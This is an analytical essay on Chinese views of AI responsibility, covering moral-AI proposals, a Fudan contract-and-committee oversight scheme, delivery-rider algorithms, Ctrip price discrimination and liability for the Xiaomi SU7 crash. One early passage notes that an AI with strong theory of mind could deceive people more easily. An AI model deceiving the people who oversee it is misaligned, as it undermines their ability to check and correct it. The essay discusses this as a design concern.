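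Their plan for such an AI draws more on biology. Among mammals, they argue, morality grew out of care for offspring and gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. A moral AI would need similar foundations, namely self-awareness, empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, part of the same research effort, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) pursue altruistic AI through theory of mind and what they call considerate self-imagination.

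Zeng and colleagues want such a machine to be supervised. They point out that an AI with a good theory of mind would also be better at deceiving people, so they combine these inner capacities with outside checks and leave the final decision to humans. They also expect people to change, with humans and AI shaping their values together in what they call a symbiotic society.

This position's strength is that it addresses a problem rules don't solve. A system much cleverer than its supervisors could follow the letter of every rule and still do terrible things, and it would be safer if it actually cared. But the position also has two difficulties. A machine that really felt distress at other people's pain could presumably suffer, so switching it off would need a moral justification, which is hard to reconcile with the official demand for controllability. And if humans and AI shape their values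 together, it becomes hard to tell whether the process has succeeded, since people might agree with the AI because it had learned from them or because it had persuaded them.

Zeng has promoted the idea abroad. In an interview quoted by Zhu, Zeng calls purely human-centred principles somewhat short-sighted, partly because they neglect nature and partly because AI might one day become a moral agent. As a member of the expert group for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, he proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Some representatives objected to the term "harmony", and the final text refers to living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Their objection is understandable, because Chinese internet users have long used "harmonise" as slang for "censor".

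### Fudan's contract with the machine

By July 2026, part of the debate had moved on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report for that month's World AI Conference, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) discuss how ethics would have to change. The report's advisers include two well-known philosophers of technology, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Liu Yongmou of Renmin University, who may not endorse everything in it.

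The report is most convincing about machines that already exist. Yang and colleagues describe an ethics of how people act together with an AI. The program ranks the options and sets the defaults, and the person accepts, ignores or corrects them. For example, a driver must be ready to take over at any moment, but the more reliable the system is, the less alert the driver becomes. The person and the program both shape the resulting action, so asking which of them was the real agent isn't very useful.

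Of these positions, this one best describes the nurse who confirms 300 triage rankings in a shift. To prevent shared responsibility from leaving no one accountable, the Fudan paper calls for a clear chain of responsibility, with logs, audits and, in high-risk settings, a human who is ultimately responsible. These measures don't require deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

Their larger proposal is an ethical contract between humans and machines. They borrow the social contract from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined people giving up their natural freedom to a sovereign in return for safety. They worry that technology giants are becoming that sovereign. They take the concept of blameworthiness from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The contract would entitle people to condemn a harmful AI system along with its investors, developers and deployers.

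It isn't clear what condemning the system adds. Elsewhere in the report, the authors discuss an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself, and whose father sued Google. They describe the AI as having neither consciousness nor the capacity for responsibility. If that is right, only the people and companies involved can be blamed, and blaming a company doesn't require a contract with a chatbot.

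The report also sets out how such a contract might work in practice:

1. The AI compares its prediction errors with those of a reference model. If the accumulated difference passes a set limit, it stops acting on its own.
2. A logic program looks for conflicting duties, such as saving a life and protecting privacy. In ordinary logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction. A four-valued logic can mark a statement as both true and false, which lets the program isolate the conflict.
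3. A small language model describes the conflict in plain language.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides, and its ruling becomes a new rule for the AI.

This proposal is usefully specific, but its first step measures surprise, which is a poor proxy for moral difficulty. If a triage model has learned from its data to rank rural patients too low, doing so again will not register as surprising, while a harmless message in a rare dialect might make it stop. The proposal aims to catch at least 90 percent of value conflicts, but checking whether it had done so would require an independent way of finding them. Waiting for a committee is also impossible in emergencies, such as when a car's brakes fail.

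For the more distant future, they imagine an "ethicist AI" that arbitrates between competing values. It would look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In their example, a hospital might treat younger patients first in 80 percent of cases and older patients first in the other 20. Such an outcome could be stable and still be unfair, because the parties may have started with very unequal power.

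A superintelligent AI would also get a vote on changes to the contract, equal to that of a human who had refused technological enhancement. The authors reason that without equal votes the contract would be a mere command, which humans would be too weak to enforce. But an equal vote doesn't make humans stronger. Software can also copy itself, so the authors would first have to decide whether a thousand copies get a thousand votes. The proposal also fits poorly with the committee in step 4, where humans make the final decision.

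### Is there a Chinese view?

None of these authors gives a company a way to escape responsibility by blaming today's machine. Beyond that, it is difficult to find a single Chinese position, or even a single Confucian one. The two Confucian chapters on cars disagree about how much to leave to the machine, though both appear in Ding and Fan's *Chinese Ethical and Legal Perspectives on Automated Vehicles*, which also includes a chapter offering a Daoist view.

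Many of the arguments aren't distinctively Chinese. Liao works mainly with Western moral theories and formal logic. Yang and colleagues want AI ethics to treat humans as its end but not its centre, which sounds like Kant, and they describe AI as reshaping the "relations of production", a phrase from Marx. They also quote Han Feizi, an ancient critic of the Confucians, who told of a patient who ignored a physician's early warnings until the disease had reached the marrow. They use the story to argue that regulators should watch how a risk develops over time.

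The older papers cited an equally mixed set of sources. Of the 262 articles that Zhu coded, 43 referred to the EU's data protection regulation, 40 to its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and 37 to the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Only 21 cited the Chinese government's Governance Principles.

Even putting family first is less distinctively Chinese than it may seem. Sui and Grève mention an American study with similar findings and say that people don't need to be Confucian to use their algorithm. Some people in ancient China also disagreed with Mencius. The rival he challenged about the neighbour's baby followed Mozi, whose school taught that people should care for everyone impartially. A car that followed Mohist principles would give the mother and each of the five pedestrians equal weight, so it would swerve.

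## The view in popular commentary: do not let companies hide behind the algorithm

Chinese philosophers disagree about machines but hold companies responsible for them. Many journalists, bloggers and app users suspect that companies will still use machines as an excuse. They are angriest when told that "the system" did something and that no employee could have done otherwise.

### "The system did it"

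智识漂流's blog post *被携程“杀熟”宰的那些年，究竟谁来赔？* (2026) makes this case against Ctrip, China's largest online travel agency. By this account, Ctrip's managers told favoured hotels orally not to sell rooms on rival sites, so no contract recorded the demand. With other hotels, software enforced low prices, and staff could say that the system had done it and they couldn't help it. The system cut the price of one Jiangsu hotel owner's holiday room from 480 yuan to 130 yuan. He switched the pricing tool off nine times, and each time Ctrip switched it back on. Perhaps no employee ever looked at his room, but someone at Ctrip had decided that hotel owners could not turn the tool off for good.

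Under this argument, a company is responsible even for bad results that no one intended, because it chose what the software should aim for. In *Reining in AI Power*, a column in the state magazine Beijing Review, Cao Jianfeng (2026) makes much the same point as Su Hua of Kuaishou, that people put the values into algorithms. If designers aim only for clicks and sales, their software may feed users vulgar content.

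Commentators treat chatbot errors in much the same way. The outlet 第一帮帮团 expressed disbelief at Baidu's excuse in the headline of its story about the Nanjing lawyer. The argument also applies to AI companions, because a company that tunes a companion to keep lonely people talking has chosen that goal. It is weaker for software agents that act on a user's instructions. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight and it buys a non-refundable ticket, the user chose the goal, and the company chose only how much the agent would do before asking.

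### Riders against the clock

The best-known example of this kind of criticism is "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which the magazine Renwu (人物, "People") published on 8 September 2020. Its reporters spent half a year interviewing riders, station managers, traffic police and sociologists. Chuang (2020), a left-wing blog about China, translated the article in full.

A former station manager for Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform, recalled that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders lost pay for late deliveries, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic. The app itself sometimes directed them the wrong way up a road, apparently because it used walking routes.

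Their speeding then made the deadlines even tighter. Suppose a lawful trip takes 35 minutes and riders who run red lights do it in 30. If the software estimates the next deadline from everyone's past trips, the deadline moves towards 30 minutes and the careful rider is late. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had studied riders since 2017, considered the shrinking deadlines the most important cause of the rise in riders' accidents. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) gives police figures for Shanghai in the first half of 2019, when parcel couriers and food riders had 325 accidents, which killed five people and injured 324. These figures can't show how many accidents looser deadlines would have prevented, but the riders' accounts fit Sun's explanation.

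Renwu's most awkward finding for the companies was that people could overrule the algorithm. Meituan's system stopped assigning orders to a rider who already had 12, but when storms brought more orders than the software could handle, station managers overrode that cap by hand to give riders more. A supervisor at Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, admitted that such interventions were meant to push every rider to the limit.

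Responsibility also became unclear when several companies were involved. According to Caixin, both platforms gave up building their own rider workforces in 2017 and turned to labour contractors, which reduced the platforms' liability. Renwu describes how this affected Lin Wei, whose leg a Meituan rider broke on the rider's first day at work. The delivery station had not insured the rider, and its manager said the station had asked him to deliver food but "never told him to run into anyone". The station agreed to pay Lin's medical bills only after his boss, who happened to know a senior Meituan employee, got the company to put pressure on it.

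Both platforms replied within a day or so. Ele.me promised a button that would let customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes. "The system is dead, but human beings are living," the company said in a statement quoted in Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*. Many users were unimpressed, because the button made the customer responsible for a deadline that Ele.me had set. Meituan's offer of an eight-minute buffer was better, since it changed the company's own rule. But one Weibo user expected riders to use the extra minutes to take more orders.

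Beijing Review, a state magazine, also ran an opinion page, *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020). This page, the Caixin report and the Weibo comment all blame the platforms, but they are different kinds of evidence. The opinion page shows that criticising delivery companies was officially acceptable within weeks. Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigations, examined the accounts and found that the 41 billion yuan Meituan listed as "rider wages" for 2019 went to contractors. The Weibo comment is only a guess, though a sensible one, about people who are paid by the order.

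### What the riders got

In July 2021, ten months after the article, seven agencies issued guidance on food delivery. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* translates it. Under the guidance, platforms should ensure that riders doing normal work earn at least the local minimum wage. Platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders, and should relax deadlines by methods such as 算法取中, literally "taking the middle" of what the algorithm produces. After a rider has made deliveries continuously for four hours, the system should send them no orders for 20 minutes.

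Investors evidently took this seriously. Meituan lost about US$60 billion in market value in two days, although a wider crackdown on technology companies was also under way. That September, Meituan published new details of how it sets delivery times, as Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reported.

The feedback loop took longer to fix. A campaign against abusive algorithms began in late 2024, and in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), the Shanghai market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) told a city legislator that delivery apps had replaced the single deadline with a range of times and removed implausibly fast orders and orders involving traffic violations from the algorithm's data. If the apps do this properly, a rider who runs a red light no longer shortens the next rider's deadline. This is the right fix, but it came more than four years after Renwu's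 readers learned about the problem.

Some of the burden has since moved back to the riders. In a later reply, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), the Shanghai regulator describes how Meituan scores riders on safety. Those with low scores get fewer orders or must attend training. Rewarding safe riding makes sense, but a rider who breaks a rule to meet an unrealistic deadline now loses orders for it. The regulator also says it has again urged platforms to bring their algorithms into line with a voluntary national standard.

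### Why loyal customers feel cheated

The other big grievance is 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". *Shashu* (杀熟) is slang for cheating people who know and trust you, which helps explain the anger. Shoppers don't expect the lowest price everywhere, but they do expect not to pay more because they are loyal customers.

Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) recounts the case people cite most. In July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu, a high-tier Ctrip customer, paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a hotel room, but the invoice at checkout showed just under 1,400. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang ordered the company to refund the difference and pay her nearly 4,800 yuan in total.

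Other users try to get around the software. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, wrote on the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu that she had been an "accomplice to an evil algorithm" and wanted to be a good person. She advises people to shop on cheap Android phones and to keep a sentence on the clipboard saying that the fare is too high and they would rather stay at home. Others share the name "momo" and a pink dinosaur avatar, and regularly clear their cookies, to try to confuse the platforms. Guo doubts that such tricks achieve much.

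In January 2026 the market and internet regulators announced rules against using data profiles to charge people different prices, according to *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) in China Daily. Weibo users said with some satisfaction that the government had now more or less admitted the practice existed.

In July the market regulator ordered Ctrip to pay 5.179 billion yuan, of which 1.658 billion was confiscated gains and 3.521 billion was a fine. 智识漂流 lists two offences, forcing hotels into exclusive deals and forcing them to give Ctrip the lowest price, though many people thought the penalty was for overcharging regular customers. Travellers got none of the money. The post's title asks who will compensate them for the years of overcharging. So far, they have to sue for compensation, as Hu did.

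听风译码 (2026) complains in *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* that Ctrip's 19 promised reforms addressed the treatment of loyal customers only with a phrase about "algorithms for good" (算法向善). Shanghai's consumer council had asked for much more, including a rebuilt pricing algorithm, transparent prices and threefold compensation paid in advance. State media joined the criticism later, when regulators had already acted and speaking out took little courage. Guangming Daily's *以法治划定算法应用边界 以伦理确立算法向善坐标* (2026), a commentary from the end of October, condemns price discrimination as "algorithmic power" that erodes fair trade and consumers' trust.

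### Is the overcharging real?

The anger over this practice is stronger than the evidence for it. 听风译码 cites a Fudan University survey from March 2025 in which over 60 percent of online travel users suspected that a platform had overcharged them in this way. But flight and hotel prices change by the hour for everyone, and a customer who sees a fare rise can't tell whether the platform overcharged them or the fare rose for everyone.

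The same post cites the American economist Benjamin Shiller, who estimated from Netflix data that personalized prices based on browsing history could raise profits by 14.55 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for prices based only on demographic data. A gain that large gives platforms a strong motive to personalize prices, but the estimate doesn't show what Ctrip charged anyone.

In June 2026 a Yangcheng Evening News journalist tested whether apps charge more on expensive phones, using the same account on a new iPhone 17 and an eight-year-old Honor phone (*“手机越贵打车越贵”？*, 2026). The ride-hailing company Didi charged almost the same on both phones for a 35-kilometre trip, though it highlighted a premium car at 101.5 yuan on the iPhone. On the travel app Qunar, the same flight cost 1,039 yuan on the iPhone and 1,030 on the Honor, because the Honor got a bigger discount.

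The nine-yuan gap may have had more to do with a "new customer" benefit than with the phone's price. Qunar offered the benefit on the Honor, where the journalist had just reinstalled the apps, having only updated them on the iPhone. The software may have classed an old customer as new. A recognised regular would still be getting worse terms, but because of their customer history rather than their phone. This fits Guo's prediction in January that platforms would leave listed prices unchanged and hand out unequal coupons instead. An engineer quoted under a false name in Qilu Evening News's *AI算法毫秒级完成看人下菜碟，老用户、苹果机易中招* (2026) describes the same method, but this is a single anonymous source.

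Companies reply that much of the outrage is fake. In August 2026 Didi denounced a wave of videos, including one claiming that it raises prices for passengers who often travel to the same place. 凤凰网科技's *平台大数据杀熟，经常去同一地点会越加价越高？滴滴回应* (2026) reports the company's statement that different people had acted out the same script without showing any real order. Didi may well be right about the videos, but outsiders can't check its pricing because platforms treat their algorithms as trade secrets. A company that wants people to stop guessing could let an independent auditor examine how it sets prices.

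Economists also have a respectable defence of charging people different prices, which Wang Xiaoye (2026) summarises in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*. They argue that it can serve more customers and make society better off overall. Suppose a room costs a hotel 200 yuan to provide, and a student would pay at most 300 and a business traveller at most 700. With a single price, the hotel earns most by charging 700, so the student stays at home, whereas both get a room if the hotel can charge each of them a different price.

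But if the traveller would pay only 380, the seller's best single price is 300 and both get rooms. Personal pricing then just takes another 80 yuan from the traveller. Wang, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects that sellers can do this systematically because they know so much more than buyers. Fairness and transparency therefore matter to the law independently of efficiency. Popular writers reach roughly the same conclusion and add that the extra 80 yuan comes from the company's best customers.

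### Who blamed whom before 2021

The most careful study of the wider online discussion is *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* by Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021). They searched WeChat public accounts and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", covering late 2014 to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, plain news and very short posts, they coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers.

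Researchers wrote 47 percent of the WeChat articles, media outlets and the technology industry 18 percent each, and the general public 6 percent. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65 percent of the answers and people from industry 16 percent.

Responsibility was the most common concern on WeChat, at 18.1 percent, followed by privacy and bias. This broad category covered both whether AI can be a moral agent and who is responsible when it fails. On Zhihu, responsibility made up only 4.1 percent of concerns, and most of those were about self-driving cars. People there worried more about jobs, inequality and what AI might do to humanity.

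Mao and Shi-Kupfer also recorded what writers wanted done, which shows roughly whom they expected to take charge:

| Recommendation | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| The state should set laws and standards | 31.2% | 15.1% |
| Several groups should share the task | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Engineers should build ethics into the design | 11% | 17% |
| Companies should regulate themselves | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| People should learn and adapt | 4.8% | 28.3% |

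Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu authors trusted company self-regulation less than WeChat authors did, but the table only weakly supports this. Just 14.2 percent of the Zhihu answers, about 53, recommended anything. The Zhihu percentages fit a total of 53 recommendations and, if so, the 5.7 percent favouring self-regulation is three recommendations. On WeChat, mainly technology companies favoured self-regulation, so the gap may reflect who was writing more than a difference in trust.

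The study's search terms probably missed most posts about delivery work and hotel prices, because a rider complaining about a deadline doesn't usually call it "AI ethics". Everything in the study also predates the main algorithm rules and the spread of chatbots. Later surveys mostly measure dislike or suspicion of particular practices. *算法价格歧视的连锁报复效应* (Niu, Ren and Qiao, 2026) examines how price discrimination reduces consumers' trust in algorithms across digital services, but it leaves open whether people blame the engineer, the manager or the regulator.

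### Those who blame the user

Not everyone blames companies. A large share of the recommendations on Zhihu tell people to adapt instead. One author advised readers to learn some programming, citing the principle from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* that those who know themselves and the enemy need not fear defeat. Programming is useful for a career, but it wouldn't have shown Hu what the hotel charged other guests.

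Other Zhihu users defended trial and error, with constant monitoring of accidents and mistakes. That is reasonable if the people who run the trial also bear the consequences of the errors, but when food delivery platforms experimented, it was the riders who had the accidents. Cao wants tolerance for errors to depend on the stakes, with strict rules for high-risk systems and flexible supervision for the rest.

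Some of the public also blamed the riders. In 2019 a Shenzhen traffic officer made two Meituan riders who had ridden against traffic write self-criticisms and read them aloud on video, and some viewers thought he had been too lenient. A pedestrian hit by a scooter is entitled to blame the rider, and can blame the platform as well, but fining individual riders does not change the deadlines they are all trying to meet.

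### What outrage can change, and whom it may target

Public anger seems to affect the rules. In 2018 users attacked a demonstration video in which Megvii monitored pupils' faces and emotions, and the education ministry later announced that it would regulate AI in schools. The 2021 rider guidance is stronger evidence, because its ban on the "strictest algorithm" closely matches Renwu's complaint. But the government already wanted more control over the technology giants and published draft antitrust guidelines two months after the article. The anger probably influenced what officials asked of the platforms more than whether they intervened.

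Renwu's record suggests where the limits are. In March 2020 the magazine, which a state publishing house owns, ran an interview with Ai Fen, a doctor who had shared early information about Covid-19 despite her hospital's warnings. The interview disappeared within hours. The article about riders, published six months later, stayed up, and its original Weibo link alone drew 3.16 million views. These are only two articles, and one of them appeared during a national emergency, but they fit the tighter limits on criticism of the state.

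Even when criticism is aimed at companies, expressing sympathy for workers is safer than reporting that they are organising. China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group, counted at least 45 strikes by food-delivery riders in 2019, up from ten in 2017. The Nation's *China’s Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* reported that censors quickly suppress news of labour action. Readers in China could therefore learn much more about riders' suffering than about their efforts to change their conditions.

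The authorities prefer to arrange talks between riders and platforms themselves. *关于省政协十三届四次会议第3021号提案的会办意见* (2026), from the Fujian market regulator (福建省市场监督管理局), describes talks at which riders could tell Meituan and other platforms face to face what was wrong with the algorithms. It also mentions a riders' festival that officials encouraged Meituan to hold, with nearly 60,000 gifts worth a little over 300,000 yuan altogether, or about five yuan each.

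## When the car drives itself, does responsibility move to its maker?

On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7, an electric car made by the Chinese phone company Xiaomi, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. The three university students inside died. The car had been steering itself and holding its speed for 17 minutes. Ctrip's staff could blame the system for a hotel's prices, but a carmaker has more reason to blame the driver, because its manual tells drivers to keep watching the road.

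Xiaomi published its own timeline on 1 April, from data it held on the car:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistance function is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns the driver that she seems distracted |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns her to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and brakes |
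| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, at a last recorded speed of about 97 km/h |

Roadworks had closed the lane and sent traffic onto the other side of the road. At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres a second, so the barrier was probably 60 to 120 metres away when the warning sounded. Hard braking from that speed takes about 65 metres on a dry road, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels another 48 metres before braking. She could have stopped in time only if the barrier was close to 120 metres away.

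Both sides of the public argument could use this timeline. Xiaomi's defenders pointed to the two earlier warnings and to the one second when the driver was formally in control. Critics answered that a company can't market a car as smart and then hand control back to the driver just before a crash. Relatives also asked whether the doors had locked after the impact. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, promised that the company would not evade its responsibility. The company said that automatic emergency braking on this version of the car didn't react to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. If that was a known limit, it is hard to call it a malfunction, but most buyers probably didn't know about it.

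The industry ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers on 16 April. It told them to test their systems properly, state the limits of each function and stop exaggerating in advertisements. According to a transcript that Reuters saw, companies could no longer advertise "smart driving" or "autonomous driving", or try out unfinished software on customers. A compulsory safety standard for driver-assistance systems followed in June 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

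### Who is driving?

Engineers sort driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which is assisted driving and includes the SU7's function, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system does all the driving under set conditions but can prompt a person to take over. At Level 4, as in a robotaxi, the system no longer relies on a person to take over.

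In China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, distinguishes assisted driving, where the user is still driving, from automated driving, where the system is. Zheng concludes that once the system drives, old rules based on a driver's mistakes no longer fit, and it would be rather inappropriate to hold the driver responsible for a crash.

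That works well at the lowest and highest levels of automation. A robotaxi passenger has no more control than a bus passenger. Level 3 is harder, because the person may lawfully stop driving but must stay available to take over.

Most Chinese drivers still use Level 2 systems. Zhao Wei, Cui Fucheng and Liu Chuntao (2026), in an industry report supported by several companies including the carmaker Changan, say Level 2 is spreading quickly into cheaper cars, while only a first batch of Level 3 models has been approved. The November 2023 pilot rules for Levels 3 and 4 required a safety operator in the driver's seat and a joint application from the carmaker and the organisation using the cars, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023).

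The names also matter commercially. Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, says that nothing below Level 3 should be called automated driving. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Pony.ai's product looks less special when carmakers call Level 2 "smart driving", but he is right that Level 2 is not automated driving.

### The driver who left his seat

In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case in which using a car's assistance system did not excuse the driver. A man identified as Wang had been drinking, switched on the system and left the driver's seat, and he was convicted of dangerous driving. Lower courts must take guiding cases into account in similar cases, so this one has more force than the "typical cases" of the Beijing Internet Court. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*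 (2026) reported the result as a single standard for courts nationwide.

According to National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), the reasoning is that an assistance system can't replace the driver. Someone who activates it is still the one driving and must keep the car safe.

This was an easy case because Wang was drunk and had put himself where he could not reach the pedals. A sober driver who watches the road, trusts a system that has braked correctly a thousand times and reacts a second late is in a very different moral position, though under this ruling she is also the driver. The ruling concerns only Wang's guilt, so a court could still find that a carmaker contributed to a crash.

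### When a defect meets a careless driver

The court's opinion of September 2026 covers that second possibility. If a defect in an assisted car and the driver's fault combine to cause the same damage, the victim can claim against both the driver and the maker or seller. The opinion cites Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which people who separately cause the same harm each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court can't determine the shares.

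The victim must show that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause the crash, but doesn't have to show that an engineer was careless, because product liability is strict.

Defects in an assistance system are hard to define. If the software should have recognised a concrete barrier and didn't, the case is fairly clear. If the maker stated in the manual that the system would not recognise barriers, it will call this a limit of the product. The victim can reply that a system that drives at 116 km/h towards things it can't recognise is unreasonably dangerous, regardless of any warning in the manual. Such a warning can weaken a buyer's complaint, but it doesn't make the car any safer for a road worker who never read it.

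The new compulsory standard will help some victims, since a car that fails it will be hard to defend. It may also help makers, because China's product quality law has traditionally defined a defect partly as a failure to meet safety standards. A maker whose car passed the tests will argue that the car can't be defective.

CCTV News's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) reports that the opinion also lets courts require the maker, seller or operator to hand over true and complete records of what the driving system did, as far as the case needs them to find the cause of a crash. The judge decides whether to require the records. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, would go further and put more of the burden of proof on whichever side has more information, which is nearly always the carmaker.

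Buyers can bring a separate claim under consumer law if a maker's or seller's advertising misleads them about a car's level of automation or its abilities. If a court finds fraud, that law allows extra damages of three times the price, which carmakers will probably fear more than any traffic fine. For a car that cost 200,000 yuan, the extra damages would be 600,000 yuan.

Before the opinion, according to Zhou Qian's commentary *划清自动驾驶责任红线* (2026), owners usually said the car had driven itself, makers said the driver hadn't taken over, and insurers had no standard for settling the claim. Zhou thinks the opinion fills this gap. It does establish whom victims can sue, but it doesn't give judges a method for choosing the percentages.

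### What the draft traffic law would change

Article 95 of the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the whole driving task in place of the driver, under the conditions it was designed for. Assisted cars, and automated cars with the system switched off, fall under the ordinary rules.

Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer answers for traffic violations that happen while the system is on, unless it proves that the violation had nothing to do with the automated-driving function. It might be able to prove this for a covered number plate, but that would be much harder if the car ran a red light.

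The draft's other duties close off some familiar excuses:

- The maker must ensure that the system can't be switched on outside its design conditions (Article 96), so it can't easily blame an owner for using it in fog.
- The police can obtain the car's data after a crash, and the maker must cooperate (Article 98).
- Ministries can order a maker to suspend a dangerous system or recall the cars (Article 101).
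- The maker must train owners, supply a plain manual and advertise honestly (Article 102).

The training duty covers owners and managers but not people who borrow the car. In the Tongling crash, Xiaomi's emergency operators learned minutes later that the driver wasn't the owner.

This applies primary responsibility to roads, and it suits them rather well because a carmaker can correct its software in every car at once. The draft also extends the idea to delivery platforms. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) reports that the draft would ban them from using algorithms to force, indulge or tacitly permit workers to break traffic rules, a practice that riders in Renwu had complained about six years earlier.

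The fines are a weak deterrent for carmakers. Article 130 sets the ordinary penalty for traffic violations at 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases. It names drivers, owners and managers but not manufacturers, and Article 103 leaves the procedure for automated cars to the police ministry. If the ministry uses the same scale, 100,000 ordinary violations would cost a carmaker at most 20 million yuan. Human drivers also risk losing their licences, but a carmaker has none to lose, so the more serious threat to it is a suspension under Article 101.

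None of this is law yet. The Standing Committee gave the draft its first reading on 25 August 2026 and published it three days later. Public comment ran until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft must then go through further rounds of review and win the votes of more than half of all the committee's members, according to Caixin's *道交法修订草案新增专章规定* (2026). There is no sign that it had passed by early December, and the wording could still change.

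### One crash, three answers

A traffic penalty punishes a broken rule, civil damages compensate a victim, and a finding of criminal guilt condemns a person and can send them to prison. Whether responsibility moves to the maker can have a different answer for each, even in the same crash, but people who ask the question often confuse the three.

Suppose a car hits and kills a worker repairing an expressway. The worker did nothing wrong, and the family's loss is 1,000,000 yuan. The figures below are illustrative and leave out insurance.

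| Version of the crash | Traffic penalty | Civil damages | Possible criminal guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving, no defect, driver on the phone | Driver | Driver pays 1,000,000 | Driver |
| Assisted driving, the system fails to detect the worker because of a defect, driver on the phone | Driver | Driver pays 600,000 and maker 400,000, if the court splits responsibility 60/40 | Driver, depending on her share of responsibility |
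| Automated driving switched on, same defect, person in the seat allowed to look at the phone | Maker, under the draft | Maker pays 1,000,000, if the family proves the defect | Probably nobody in the car |

In the second version, the family has to collect from both the driver and the maker. Under Article 1172 each defendant owes only its own share, so if the driver can pay only 200,000 yuan, the family receives 600,000 in total and can't claim the shortfall from the maker. If the court can't tell how much each contributed, each owes 500,000. If the driver had died instead, her family would presumably recover only the maker's 400,000, because her own fault would reduce the claim.

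Insurance reduces the burden on the driver. Compulsory cover pays first, up to 200,000 yuan, and many owners buy more. The driver's insurer therefore pays most of her share, and it has lawyers and a good reason to argue that the maker should pay 60 percent.

The driver's share of responsibility can also affect whether she goes to prison. Under the Supreme People's Court's long-standing interpretation, causing one death is generally a crime if the driver bears full or main responsibility for the accident, but the threshold is three deaths if she bears equal responsibility. She could therefore avoid prison if a defect in the car leads the police to find equal rather than main responsibility, although that finding is separate from the civil percentages.

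In the third version, the family would have difficulty proving the defect. Article 97 puts the burden of proof on the maker only for traffic violations. For damages, the draft keeps the present rule that "the motor vehicle side" (机动车一方) compensates a pedestrian who wasn't at fault. That phrase normally means the driver or owner and the insurer. The chapter on automated cars doesn't specify whether it includes the maker.

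The family could end up with even less, because the same rule limits compensation to 10 percent when the vehicle side was not at fault. Courts generally take this limit to apply when the pedestrian caused the accident. But the owner of an automated car could argue that she was not at fault because she was allowed to look at her phone, and try to use the limit even against a blameless victim. If that argument worked and nobody could prove a defect, the family would get at most 100,000 yuan. I think judges would resist it, but legislators could remove the risk with one sentence in the next draft.

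Criminal guilt doesn't move to the maker in the same way. A company can be fined when its car runs a red light, even if no employee knew, but a conviction normally requires that someone did wrong. The draft allows prosecution of those who make or sell cars below the national safety standards. If a system met every standard and still killed someone, there would probably be no one to convict. That isn't necessarily a failure, because if the family is paid and the maker has to fix the software in every car, it isn't obvious what imprisoning one engineer would add.

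### The last second

National Business Daily describes a pattern in recent crashes in which the assistance system switches itself off about a second before impact. At Level 2 this does not change who the driver is, because the human is driving even while the system is on. But it allows the maker to say in a press release that the system was not active at the time of the collision.

The pattern would matter more under the draft law. Article 97 applies while automated driving is active, and Article 95 treats a car with the system off as an ordinary car. Read literally, these articles would make the passenger in a Level 3 car the responsible driver even if the system handed over control one second before the car hit a barrier. The draft has no rule on how much warning a person must get before becoming responsible.

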